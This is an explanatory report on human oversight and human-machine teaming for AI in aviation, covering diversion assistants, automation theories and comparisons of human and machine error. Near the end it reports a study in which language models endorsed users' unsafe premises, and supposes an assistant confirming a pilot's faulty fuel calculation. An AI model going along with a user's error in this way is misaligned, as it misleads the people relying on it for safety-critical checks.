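# Human oversight and human-machine teaming as a safety approach for AI in aviation

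## How pilots, controllers and machines share the work

Human oversight in aviation means that operators (pilots, air traffic controllers and remote supervisors) watch automated equipment during a flight and step in when it goes wrong. Computers in cockpits and control centres also warn people about mistakes they have made or dangers they have missed. For decades, aviation's automated systems followed rules that engineers had written. Manufacturers and research institutes are now building learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and aviation regulators want people to oversee those as well. Some designers want to go beyond oversight to human-machine teaming, in which a person and a machine work towards shared goals and pass tasks back and forth during the flight.

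### The cockpit

An airliner normally carries two pilots. At any moment, one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. Under *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance for airlines, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and speed whether the autopilot is on or off. The pilot monitoring compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, calls out any deviation, and takes over if the other pilot does not correct it in time. When they swap roles, one hands over out loud and the other accepts out loud, so that both know who is flying. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". According to ACT ARC, a US advisory committee on airline training, the FAA began promoting the newer name in 2003 because it reasoned that a title should describe what a pilot does.

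The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the height, heading or path the crew has selected, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power. The flight management computer stores the planned route, calculates the path along it and sends that path to the autopilot, but none of these systems chooses where to land.

An autopilot in the wrong mode will fly the wrong path even when the equipment is working properly, so the FAA wants pilots to read the mode display after every change they make. It also recommends "reasonableness checks", in which a pilot judges whether a computer's answer makes sense given everything else they know. Some checks involve only the pilots, as in the checklist routine that the FAA (2017) describes, where one pilot reads out an item and the other verifies it and answers.

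### The control room

Under FAA rules, a controller's first duty is to keep aircraft apart and issue safety alerts. Tower controllers do this on and around the runways, terminal controllers in the busy airspace near airports, and en-route controllers in the sectors between. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), since replaced by later editions, an en-route sector can have one, two or three people. The radar controller talks to the aircraft. A radar associate coordinates with neighbouring sectors, manages the flight data and shares the duty of keeping aircraft apart. The whole team is responsible for the sector under these rules, with no absolute divisions between positions.

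Controllers also have a machine check on their work, the short-term conflict alert. It uses surveillance tracks to predict whether two aircraft are about to come too close, and gives up to two minutes' warning. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air navigation organisation, explains that controllers need the alert because people perceive and interpret selectively, so a conflict can build up on the screen without the controller noticing. The alert runs on separate logic and does not depend on what the controller was looking at. It is hard to tune. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, designers have to keep false alarms down while still making sure that every real conflict triggers a warning in time.

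A newer version also reads the altitude the crew has selected. If a controller clears an aircraft to an unsafe level, or a pilot mishears the number, the alert can go off before the aircraft starts to climb, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking.

EUROCONTROL sets the condition that a control centre should not take the alert into account when calculating how many aircraft a sector can handle. Otherwise managers could add traffic because the alert exists, and the alert would increase capacity instead of safety.

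### One task, four steps

When a storm prevents an airliner from landing at its destination, the crew has to choose another airport and get there. For bad weather, the flight plan already names two alternates, but these may have problems too by the time the crew needs them. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, reports that only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of flights in American and European airspace divert. It also reports that the decision can take up to 20 minutes. At the paper's assumed cruising speed of 840 kilometres per hour, the aircraft covers 280 kilometres in that time, so an airport that was within reach at the start may no longer be.

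Many airlines teach a decision routine called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then decision, execution and check. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, note that the dash stands for a pause to reflect before deciding. A coarser split into four steps works better for comparing people with machines: gather information, interpret it, decide, act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a scheme of this kind for choosing which functions to automate, and warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Handing a machine one step therefore changes the steps the person keeps.

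**Gather.** Today the crew collects information by hand. They get the weather from the controller, the briefing papers and the aircraft's radar, the state of the aircraft from a cockpit display, and the airline's wishes by satellite phone. A conventional program can fetch most of this and show it in one place. The German tool runs on a tablet and evaluates 16 categories of information, and pilots can look up the source and age of each item. A learned system is more useful when the input is messy, such as radio speech or camera images.

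**Interpret.** Someone has to relate a report of wind and visibility to the particular aircraft and runway before it is useful. Pilots do this from experience. Zhang and colleagues treat a diversion as a process rather than a single moment, because crews keep a plan B in mind throughout a normal flight. Their test system uses conventional programming to compare each airport with preset criteria, marking it yellow if it barely meets one and red if it fails. Interpretation can also mean estimating a risk. The European Regions Airline Association's *Early Diversion Detection System* describes a tool that rates how likely the weather is to force a diversion, to help a pilot choose between waiting and leaving.

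In *HARVIS*, Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022) used machine learning for this step in an assistant for single-pilot airliners. They trained a group of neural networks on past weather reports and flight tracks to predict which runway an aircraft will land on, given the weather report from 30 minutes earlier. Another network forecasts the flight path from the aircraft's recent positions and the pattern of earlier flights. The runway networks learned the link between wind and runway from the records rather than from a hand-written rule, and they also learned any other patterns the records contained.

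**Decide.** The German tool scores the airports and recommends three. Its general mode gives most weight to the forecast for the time of arrival, the kinds of approach each runway offers, and how busy the airport is. Other modes, for a medical emergency or a technical fault, use different weights. Pilots can change the priorities, and they can replace the third airport with one they choose to see why their choice scored lower. A learned system could instead rank airports by imitating the choices of earlier crews, including the bad ones.

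Niermann and colleagues observe that people favour airports ahead of them even when the best one lies behind, and that pilots more readily accept suggestions within about 30 degrees of the current heading. The tool's scoring also gives priority to airports ahead, with good reason, because the aircraft keeps flying forward while the crew thinks. The tool still examines the airports behind, but favouring the same airports as the pilots makes it a weaker check on their judgement.

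At this point, pilots contribute partly by knowing things the ranking doesn't include. When Bejarano and colleagues simulated an engine failure, some pilots passed over the first suggestion because they wanted a longer runway or an airport with a repair hangar.

**Act.** The crew asks for a new clearance, the controller fits the aircraft into the traffic, a pilot enters the route, and the flight management computer and autopilot fly it. Conventional automation has long handled the flying, and it can also plan the path. For severe emergencies, the HARVIS assistant uses a search algorithm instead of its neural networks. The algorithm grows a tree of flyable segments outward from the aircraft until the branches reach the final approaches of runways within range. A learned system could help by recognising the runway through a camera and guiding the landing.

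### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose the assistant has chosen an airport. The pilot is in the loop if nothing changes until a pilot accepts the choice, and on the loop if the assistant enters the new route and begins the turn by itself while the pilot watches and can cancel.

Being out of the loop is a condition of the operator and can arise under either arrangement. After watching an uneventful flight for three hours, a pilot may no longer have a clear idea of the fuel, the weather and the nearby airports. That pilot has lost situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The pilot may still have the formal power to accept or cancel the suggested airport but be unable to tell in time whether it is a terrible choice. To prevent this, the FAA tells pilots to stay in the loop by "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot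 flies it.

Usage of these terms varies. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) places a supervisor "over" the loop and a person "outside" it when their machine partner is carrying out a task autonomously. Here, "outside" describes how the work is arranged, not how alert or well informed the person is. The distinction matters because a regulator can prescribe an arrangement but not a pilot's alertness or understanding of the situation. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, acknowledges this when it writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

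Teaming would change how crews and machines communicate. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) describes a cockpit assistant planned by HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, that would negotiate a weather diversion with the crew. The assistant would weigh runway length, fuel, distance and the passengers' onward connections, while the crew stayed in charge. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* sets out a way for the crew and such an assistant to communicate in both directions through "intentions". In a full team, the machine might also take over monitoring the weather while the pilots deal with a sick passenger, then hand the task back afterwards.

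Drogoul and Palanque cite EASA's distinction between cooperation, in which the person and the machine have separate goals, and collaboration, in which they share one. By that standard, most diversion assistants are still tools. The eight pilots who tried HARVIS liked the idea but said it presented raw information and never challenged their reasons the way a human colleague would have.

### What is in use, in trial and on paper

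Machine-learning systems already do supporting tasks in aviation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* reported that by April 2024 Europe had prototypes, products and services for speech recognition, passenger support and traffic-flow planning. Help for pilots and controllers in their core tasks is less advanced. In September 2026, EASA described the industry as exploring such help and expected the next uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

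The diversion assistants fit that description. Eighteen airline pilots have evaluated the German tool's interface in workshops, and a project that began in 2025 is meant to prepare the tool for the market. Fliegerfaust's *AI in commercial aviation* reports that Airbus went further in January 2023, when it flew an A350-1000 with automated diversion support and vision-aided landing, though the system was a demonstrator and not a product.

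Operations with no person present are at the proposal stage. The regulator, EASA, sorts AI into levels by how much of the work stays with a human. In June 2026 it published draft guidance on the highest level, where the responsible person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in August.

### How a learned system differs

Engineers can fully specify some programs in advance, such as one that compares the crosswind at an airport with the aircraft's limit and turns a box red when the wind is too strong. Such programs can have bugs, but a tester can check the code against the specification. Some AI systems can be specified this way too, since Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, counts systems that reason from written rules as AI.

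Engineers build a learned system by choosing examples and a training procedure, which adjusts the system until its outputs fit the examples. EASA points out that nobody can separate the system's behaviour from the data and the learning process, and that written requirements may not fully describe that behaviour. For example, it would be hard to specify in words every image that contains a runway.

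Performance also depends on the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the developers have shown that the system works as intended. A network that predicts runway use from past traffic may be accurate until the airport changes its night-time noise rules, and then keep predicting the old pattern with no sign of error. Engineers can usually find the limits of a conventional program by reading its code, but they have to find those of a learned system by testing it.

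Drogoul and Palanque illustrate the problem with a learned detector for debris on runways. Its best accuracy was about 94 per cent, which they read as one error in 16, a poor rate for safety-critical equipment. The counts they quote look worse, because the detector found 1,566 objects but missed 215, or about one in eight, and raised 134 false alarms.

Adding a person to a machine reduces missed hazards only if the person catches some that the machine misses. Suppose a runway detector and a human inspector each miss one object in eight. If their misses are independent, together they miss about one in 64. If small, dark objects on wet tarmac defeat both of them, they may still miss one in eight, and the second check adds nothing. Cases in which both miss the same hazard are joint failures, and their frequency can't be worked out from the separate error rates. The inspector may also look less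 carefully once the detector is running, or overrule it when it is right. We therefore need evidence on when adding a person to a machine, or a machine to a person, reduces accidents, which is a narrower question than whether people or machines are more reliable.

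## Theories of why supervising a capable machine is hard

### Dividing the work by who does it best

In 1951, ten American psychologists led by Paul Fitts advised the board planning the country's future air traffic control system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), included two lists addressing which jobs should go to people and which to machines. According to the lists, people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant part of long experience, and reasoning from examples to a general rule. Machines were better at speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, reasoning from fixed rules, and doing several things at once.

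Measurements supported some of these entries. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

The lists suggest giving each job to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Which one is better changes as machines improve, and Fitts and colleagues said they could not foresee what later machines would do. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason from examples or match a person's versatility at recognising objects. Learned systems now do both when they find a runway in a camera image, so several entries would have to move to the machine's list.

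The lists also rate the person and the machine separately, a problem that updating the lists would not fix. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues at NASA (2025) object in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that such lists include no theory of why people do a task well or badly. A designer who reads "people are bad at this" may assume that can't be changed, when a different display or job would have changed it.

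Monitoring is the most important example. Fitts and colleagues doubted that it would work to have automatic equipment control air traffic while people watch. People with nothing to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Even someone who is awake can't take over in an emergency without understanding what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. The group recommended instead that machines monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The conflict alert in today's control rooms partly follows this advice, but it only warns the controller and doesn't block the mistake.

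The chairman of the committee that submitted the 1951 report expected some readers to dispute its claim that people are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues point out that the claim was about passive monitoring. The report supports their reading, since it attributes the weakness to long inactivity and recommends giving operators an active role. If the weakness comes from the job, designers can address it by changing the job.

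### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what goes wrong is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate, which are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

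Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots the target and corrects. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy handling.

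Knowledge also fades when a machine takes over the work, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The same worry applies to pilots who have used an autopilot on nearly every flight of their careers.

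The supervising operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Someone who controls a process by hand develops predictions and plans over time. Bainbridge notes that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot gets no such time to prepare before an autopilot disconnects. Plant staff can sometimes shut the process down while they think, but a pilot in the air has to keep the aircraft stable.

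Watching a machine for failures is also hard. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

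Bainbridge calls judging the computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

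That last step goes too far, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A pilot who cannot rank 40 airports in a minute can still see that the recommended airport's runway is too short. But the argument holds for errors that look reasonable, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

Bainbridge's remedies have drawbacks. Automation should fail obviously, because a system that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it can no longer compensate. For example, an autopilot can hide a worsening imbalance by holding the wings level. If operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they understand and work at a pace they can keep up with, even when a faster method exists. Operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise in a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault,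 so the training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

Bainbridge argues that automating a task doesn't necessarily remove its difficulties, but this isn't a case against automation. She cites a study in which an autopilot improved overall performance in a complex cockpit simulation, although people did better by hand on a simpler control task.

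### Levels of automation

Designers also needed a way to describe how much they were automating. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which puts the human in the loop. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, which puts the human on the loop. From level 7 up it acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

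The scale mostly describes who chooses and who acts, but a machine can also collect information and interpret it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave each of the four functions (gather, interpret, decide, act) its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed that designers judge a combination of levels first by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

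Two warning systems show why the separate levels are useful. Controllers have the short-term conflict alert, and pilots have the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns them of the same danger.

| Function | Short-term conflict alert | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | High: receives surveillance tracks automatically | High: picks up signals from nearby aircraft |
| Interpret | High: predicts which aircraft will come too close | High: predicts how soon they will meet |
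| Decide | Low: the controller works out a solution | High: selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb |
| Act | Low: the controller gives an instruction and a pilot carries it out | Usually low: the pilot flies the manoeuvre, though some autopilots can do it |

The two systems differ mainly in the third row. Controllers who get an alert still practise resolving conflicts, but pilots who follow TCAS get no practice at choosing how to avoid the other aircraft. By Bainbridge's reasoning, their ability to make that choice should fade. That loss may be acceptable when pilots have only seconds to act.

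William Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration thinks levels of automation hide most of what engineers need to know. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022) uses the car industry's scale as an example. Driving involves controlling speed, steering, and responding to hazards, both in normal conditions and after a failure, which makes six functions. For each one, a person or a machine must also judge whether the conditions are suitable, which makes 12. Separating decisions from actions makes 24. A person or a machine could handle each of the 24, but the car industry's standard has only six levels.

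Kaliardos accepts that a rough scale can help people describe a system or organise research. The FAA's own design standard includes one, a table of levels from high to low in the chapter *Automation* (2003). Problems arise when regulators attach requirements to the levels. Kaliardos reads a report from an FAA advisory committee on drones as recommending that an aircraft's level determine its equipment and its pilot's qualifications. But one aircraft can have many functions at different levels.

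The same criticism applies to "in the loop" and "on the loop". An airline pilot may approve each change of route while the autothrottle adjusts the engines without approval, which puts the pilot in the loop for routing and on the loop for thrust. The terms are only clear when they refer to a particular function. Separate levels for four functions improve on a single scale, but are still too coarse for approving a design and work better as a list of questions about it.

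### What the operator has to know

Levels of automation describe how much of the work the machine does. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people keep track of changing situations, instead asked what the operator must know to step in. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, call Endsley's three-level model the most commonly used account of situation awareness. Its levels are perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot might perceive a strong wind across the runway, comprehend that it exceeds the aircraft's limit, and project that the storm will reach the alternate airport before the aircraft does. A pilot with a good display can perceive the situation and still be unable to project what will happen next.

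On this account, operators fall out of the loop because of poor displays, lapses in attention, complacency, and the loss of engagement that comes from watching instead of doing. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result the "automation conundrum": the more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over.

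Endsley thinks AI inherits these problems and adds five ironies. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, was based on the chatbots of early 2023 and is now less convincing as a general claim. A narrower version still holds, because a learned system can fail outside its operational design domain. The other four mostly get worse as AI improves, so later progress hasn't weakened them.

One theory is that more capable and adaptive systems are harder for people to understand. Operators predict what a machine will do from a mental model of how it works. With a learned system, they have to build that model from experience, and they often get it wrong. Even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system relies on. This goes beyond Bainbridge's problem of checking, because the computer her operator supervised followed rules that an engineer with enough time could have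 checked afterwards.

If its designers let the system keep learning in service, an operator's mental model of it may become out of date. Kaliardos assumes that training stops before the system enters service, in which case its behaviour changes only when someone installs a new version. Operators would still have to learn what had changed, but an airline would know when the change was coming and could schedule training for it.

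A capable system also weakens the habits people use to protect themselves. People slow down and look for more information when they realise they've lost track of a situation, but they are bad at telling when they have lost track. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. Both can be true, since a driver may look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others.

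Bias in training data can also leave a system with blind spots that neither its developers nor its users know about. Operators could compensate if they reached their own judgement first, but Endsley argues that people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree with it. Their errors are then no longer independent of the machine's, so they and the machine are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

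The last irony is that fluent language can make an assistant easier to use but harder to doubt. People judge information partly by its source, its age, and whether other information contradicts it, and a smooth spoken answer can leave all of that out. The German diversion tool lets pilots look up the source and age of each item, while an assistant that simply says "Leipzig is your best option" gives them neither.

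Endsley's main remedy is transparency. Explanations help people learn about a system in training, but a pilot has no time to study one in an emergency. The display should therefore show in real time what information the system is using, what it expects to happen, what it will do next and how confident it is. An operator who is looking elsewhere will still miss this information.

### Teammate or tool

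Some researchers think the solution is to make the machine a teammate. In Endsley's view, such a machine would monitor the person's performance, adjust to the person's goals, and offer information or help without being asked. Neogi and colleagues hold that team members must depend on each other as well as share a goal, and that a machine teammate needs more independence than current systems have. When a machine seems able to act and adapt by itself, people may start cooperating with it as they would with a colleague.

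In principle, sharing the work with the machine addresses Bainbridge's complaint, because it keeps the operator in practice and up to date with events, which watching alone does not. But Tokadlı and Dorneich, who compared case studies of reduced airline crews and long space missions, point out that people and machines have unequal abilities as teammates. Findings about human crews may therefore not apply to human-machine teams.

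It is also unclear what the members of such a team should share. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues distinguish shared awareness, in which everyone has the same picture, from distributed awareness, in which each member holds a part and they coordinate. A common picture makes coordination easier, but it can also make the members less able to catch each other's errors. If a pilot and an assistant rely on the same outdated weather report, they will agree and both be wrong.

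Kaliardos objects to the vocabulary of human-machine teaming. FAA rules use words like "confusion" to describe a system's effect on pilots, never what the equipment does. The agency won't accept "situation awareness" alone as the purpose of a display. The stated purposes of the TCAS traffic display include helping pilots spot other aircraft through the window and prepare for a manoeuvre. Engineers can test whether the display does these things, but they can't test whether a machine has "mutual trust" with a pilot until someone specifies what the machine must do.

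Kaliardos also argues that the basic principles of human-automation interaction haven't changed. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) says that people working with AI must be able to understand and predict it, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with it, and control it in time. Kaliardos quotes these conditions with the word "AI" left blank and observes that "automation" fits just as well. Kaliardos concedes that machine learning brings operators one new problem, which is that its outputs are hard to explain.

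Endsley and Kaliardos disagree less than it first appears, since Endsley also says that the old problems remain and Kaliardos also accepts that opacity is new. Kaliardos has the better case on the wording. For example, "shared awareness" could become a requirement that the assistant display the weather report it used and warn the crew when a newer one arrives. If designers can translate every part of teaming in this way, they lose nothing by dropping the metaphor. But the translation leaves out how people respond to a machine that behaves like a colleague. They might challenge it more readily or trust it too much.

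Developers also haven't settled whether their AI assistants need teaming at all or should just be tools. This was one of the main questions to come out of a 25-minute workshop that Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues held with 20 people working on assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. The researchers concluded that current automation isn't advanced enough for effective teaming. The workshop was too short and too small to represent the industry, but its participants were building these systems.

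### What the theories leave open

In NASA's 2025 review of the field, *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues call for research on how whole teams perform, what happens when designers change who does what, how people and machines should communicate, and how to show that learned components are correct and harmless. The companion paper by Neogi and colleagues identifies three gaps. Researchers have little data on how people keep operations safe on ordinary days, because they have mostly studied errors. They don't know which divisions of work help people cope with surprises. Too few studies bring together the disciplines needed to understand how people and machines affect each other.

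The first gap matters most for deciding what to automate. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55 per cent of them, and in over 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A comparison that counts only human errors would miss these rescues. The analysis covered only successes, though, so it can't show how often pilots fail in similar situations.

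The NASA paper also identifies a source of extra work that the older theories mostly left out. When a machine has the authority to do something and a person is responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine, which takes time and information. A team at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of 60 drone delivery flights in which one vehicle had a failing battery. The researchers varied who had which information and when checks took place. No arrangement detected the problem perfectly, and checking added to everyone's workload. When workloads were heavy, the checks came too late. The simulated agents couldn't get bored, so bad timing and missing information can defeat oversight even when attention never lapses.

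New designs may make supervision harder. A team at MIT examined 101 interactions between parts of aerospace systems, including some in which people and machines hand control back and forth or change who is in charge. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these complications. The team found most of its examples in the teaming literature, so the examples may not be typical.

We also can't tell from theory whether automation that makes crews worse at taking over makes flying more dangerous. Suppose that without the automation, one flight in 1,000 has an emergency that the crew must resolve, and crews fail one time in 100. That gives one accident per 100,000 flights. Now suppose automation handles most of these emergencies, so only one flight in 10,000 needs the crew to step in. If lack of practice raises the crews' failure rate to one in 20, the accident rate halves, to one in 200,000.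 If it raises the failure rate to one in five, the accident rate doubles, to one in 50,000. Bainbridge and Endsley give good reasons to expect crews to fail more often, but we can only learn how much more often by measuring.

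## What human and machine errors have in common

How often a crew recovers from a machine's failure depends partly on whether the crew and the machine fail in the same situations.

### How psychologists classify human error

The standard vocabulary for human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) summarises it. A pilot who means to select 4,000 feet and selects 5,000 has made a slip. A pilot who forgets to set the flaps has had a lapse. A mistake is a bad plan that someone carries out correctly, such as diverting to an airport whose runway is too short. Deliberate rule-breaking is a violation. Machines can often catch slips by comparing an action with a clearance or a limit. Mistakes are harder to catch because the checker has to judge the plan.

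Reason also separated active failures from latent conditions. A controller who clears an aircraft onto an occupied runway commits an active failure. The roster that left the controller alone on a night shift is a latent condition, and it may have done no visible harm for years. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation accident analysts use, builds on this idea with four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the organisation.

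Jens Rasmussen divided behaviour into three levels by how much thought it takes. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) illustrates them with driving, but they fit flying just as well. Skill-based behaviour is nearly automatic after training, like holding the wings level. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, like the checklist for an engine fire, and can go wrong when someone picks the wrong procedure. When no procedure fits, knowledge-based behaviour uses an understanding of the situation to work out a plan. Uncertainty grows with each level. Slips and lapses mostly occur at the skill level, and mistakes at the other two.

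These schemes fit machine-learning systems only partly. Kaliardos likens machine learning to human intuition, since neither follows explicit rules, and conventional software to deliberate analysis. By that analogy, a neural network that finds runways in camera images works at the skill level. But it can't make a slip in Reason's sense, because it has no intention separate from its output. When it is wrong, it still behaves as its training shaped it to, but not as its developers intended.

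Classifications of machine failure reflect this. CSET's *AI Accidents*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes three types. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system's objective differs subtly from what its developers intended. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system, which is closer to one of Reason's latent conditions than to an error by the machine.

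### Failing outside past experience

Cummings calls an algorithm brittle when it can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. For example, a driving system may lose its lane when snow covers part of the markings, while a human driver infers where the rest of the line is. A camera-based landing system trained on clear runways could fail in the same way if snow hid the centreline, whereas a pilot would work out its position from the edge lights.

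Cummings's explanation is that people combine bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from the senses, with top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps from knowledge and expectation. In 2021 Cummings argued that machine learning had only bottom-up reasoning. That fairly described the vision systems of the time but is no longer true of learned systems in general.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared doctors with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, on 40 cases. The model got 36 right. Most of the senior doctors were right in 23 cases, and most of the intermediate doctors in 16. A disease a doctor sees once in a career may appear in many of the textbooks and papers a model trained on.

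People and AI models share a source of error, because both generalise from past cases and do worse the less a new case resembles them. But their past cases differ, so a situation outside one's experience may be familiar to the other. An assistant trained on decades of incident reports might recognise a fault that no pilot at the airline has seen, but miss a recent change in an airport's noise rules that every local pilot knows about. This difference gives each a chance to catch the other's errors.

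### Misreading ambiguous signals

Top-down reasoning also misleads people. Cummings gives the example of the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which most people see two overlapping triangles where there are only notched circles and V shapes. A pilot who expects a clearance to 4,000 feet can hear "4,000" in a crackling transmission for much the same reason.

Learned systems can also fill gaps with what usually happens. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings describes a driverless Cruise taxi that began a left turn in June 2022 as another car approached. The taxi's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn off, although the car was going too fast to turn. The taxi braked in the middle of the junction and the car hit it. Other cars have braked hard for no obvious reason, and by May 2022 the US road safety regulator had received 758 complaints of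 this "phantom braking" in two Tesla models.

Newer language models can also respond inconsistently to the same information. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites medical research in which a model's accuracy changed when researchers put the same facts in a different order. Models also gave inconsistent answers when researchers repeated the same input. A pilot who asked an assistant built on such a model twice about the same oil-pressure warning could get two different diagnoses.

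Humans and machines will both misinterpret some ambiguous signals. Cummings mentions speech software that recognizes the speech of a New Yorker but not of someone from Appalachia. Software that checks pilots' read-backs of clearances could have the same weakness, and human controllers also struggle with unfamiliar accents on a noisy frequency, so both may accept the same wrong read-back. The controller can ask the pilot to repeat it, and so can the software if its designers have included that function.

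### Fixing on one cue

Under pressure, people may concentrate on one problem and stop noticing everything else, which psychologists call cognitive tunnelling. A crew trying to find out why a landing-gear light hasn't come on may stop checking the altitude. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) cites an experiment in which even expert observers missed a conspicuous anomaly during a routine diagnostic task.

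A learned system can also depend too heavily on one cue, but for a different reason. Training favours any feature that predicts the right answer, so a network might learn to find runways by the mown grass around them. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In a related failure in March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, the software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended. It then rejected data from the car's laser sensor, which had located the bus correctly. A landing system could similarly rely on its estimate of height and discard a correct altimeter reading.

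The likeness between a pilot's tunnelling and a network's shortcut is mostly an analogy. Tunnelling comes and goes with stress, and a colleague can often break it by calling out "altitude", whereas a shortcut is present on every flight until the developers retrain the network. Amoei and colleagues make the same point about anchoring, in which a doctor fixes on a first impression: "A shared label does not necessarily prove shared cases." Language models have anchored in similar tests, plausibly because of what the prompt contains and in what order.

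### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

People misjudge their own reliability in both directions. Radpour cites research in which people overestimated how well they were monitoring their own knowledge. But programmers underestimated the reliability of their own programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-one of the programmers gave estimates, with a median of 95 per cent, while every program in the experiment worked on more than 99 per cent of the tests.

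Endsley warned that a language model's fluent wording can hide its errors. The model may also go along with the user's errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models endorsed unsafe premises instead of correcting them. If a tired pilot asked such an assistant to confirm a fuel calculation based on the wrong aircraft weight, the assistant might do so without correcting the weight.

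Human and machine errors can look similar but need different remedies. Engineers can run a network on thousands of recorded approaches, compare its confidence scores with how often it was right, and add a monitor that rejects doubtful outputs. No one can test and monitor a particular pilot this way at four in the morning.

### Depending on earlier choices

Gursel and colleagues quote an estimate that human error causes 75 per cent of aviation accidents. Kaliardos calls it illogical to conclude from such figures, as people sometimes do, that removing the pilot would remove most accidents. Automation introduces its own failures, human errors shift elsewhere and may become more serious, and the figure does not count the accidents that people prevent by adapting.

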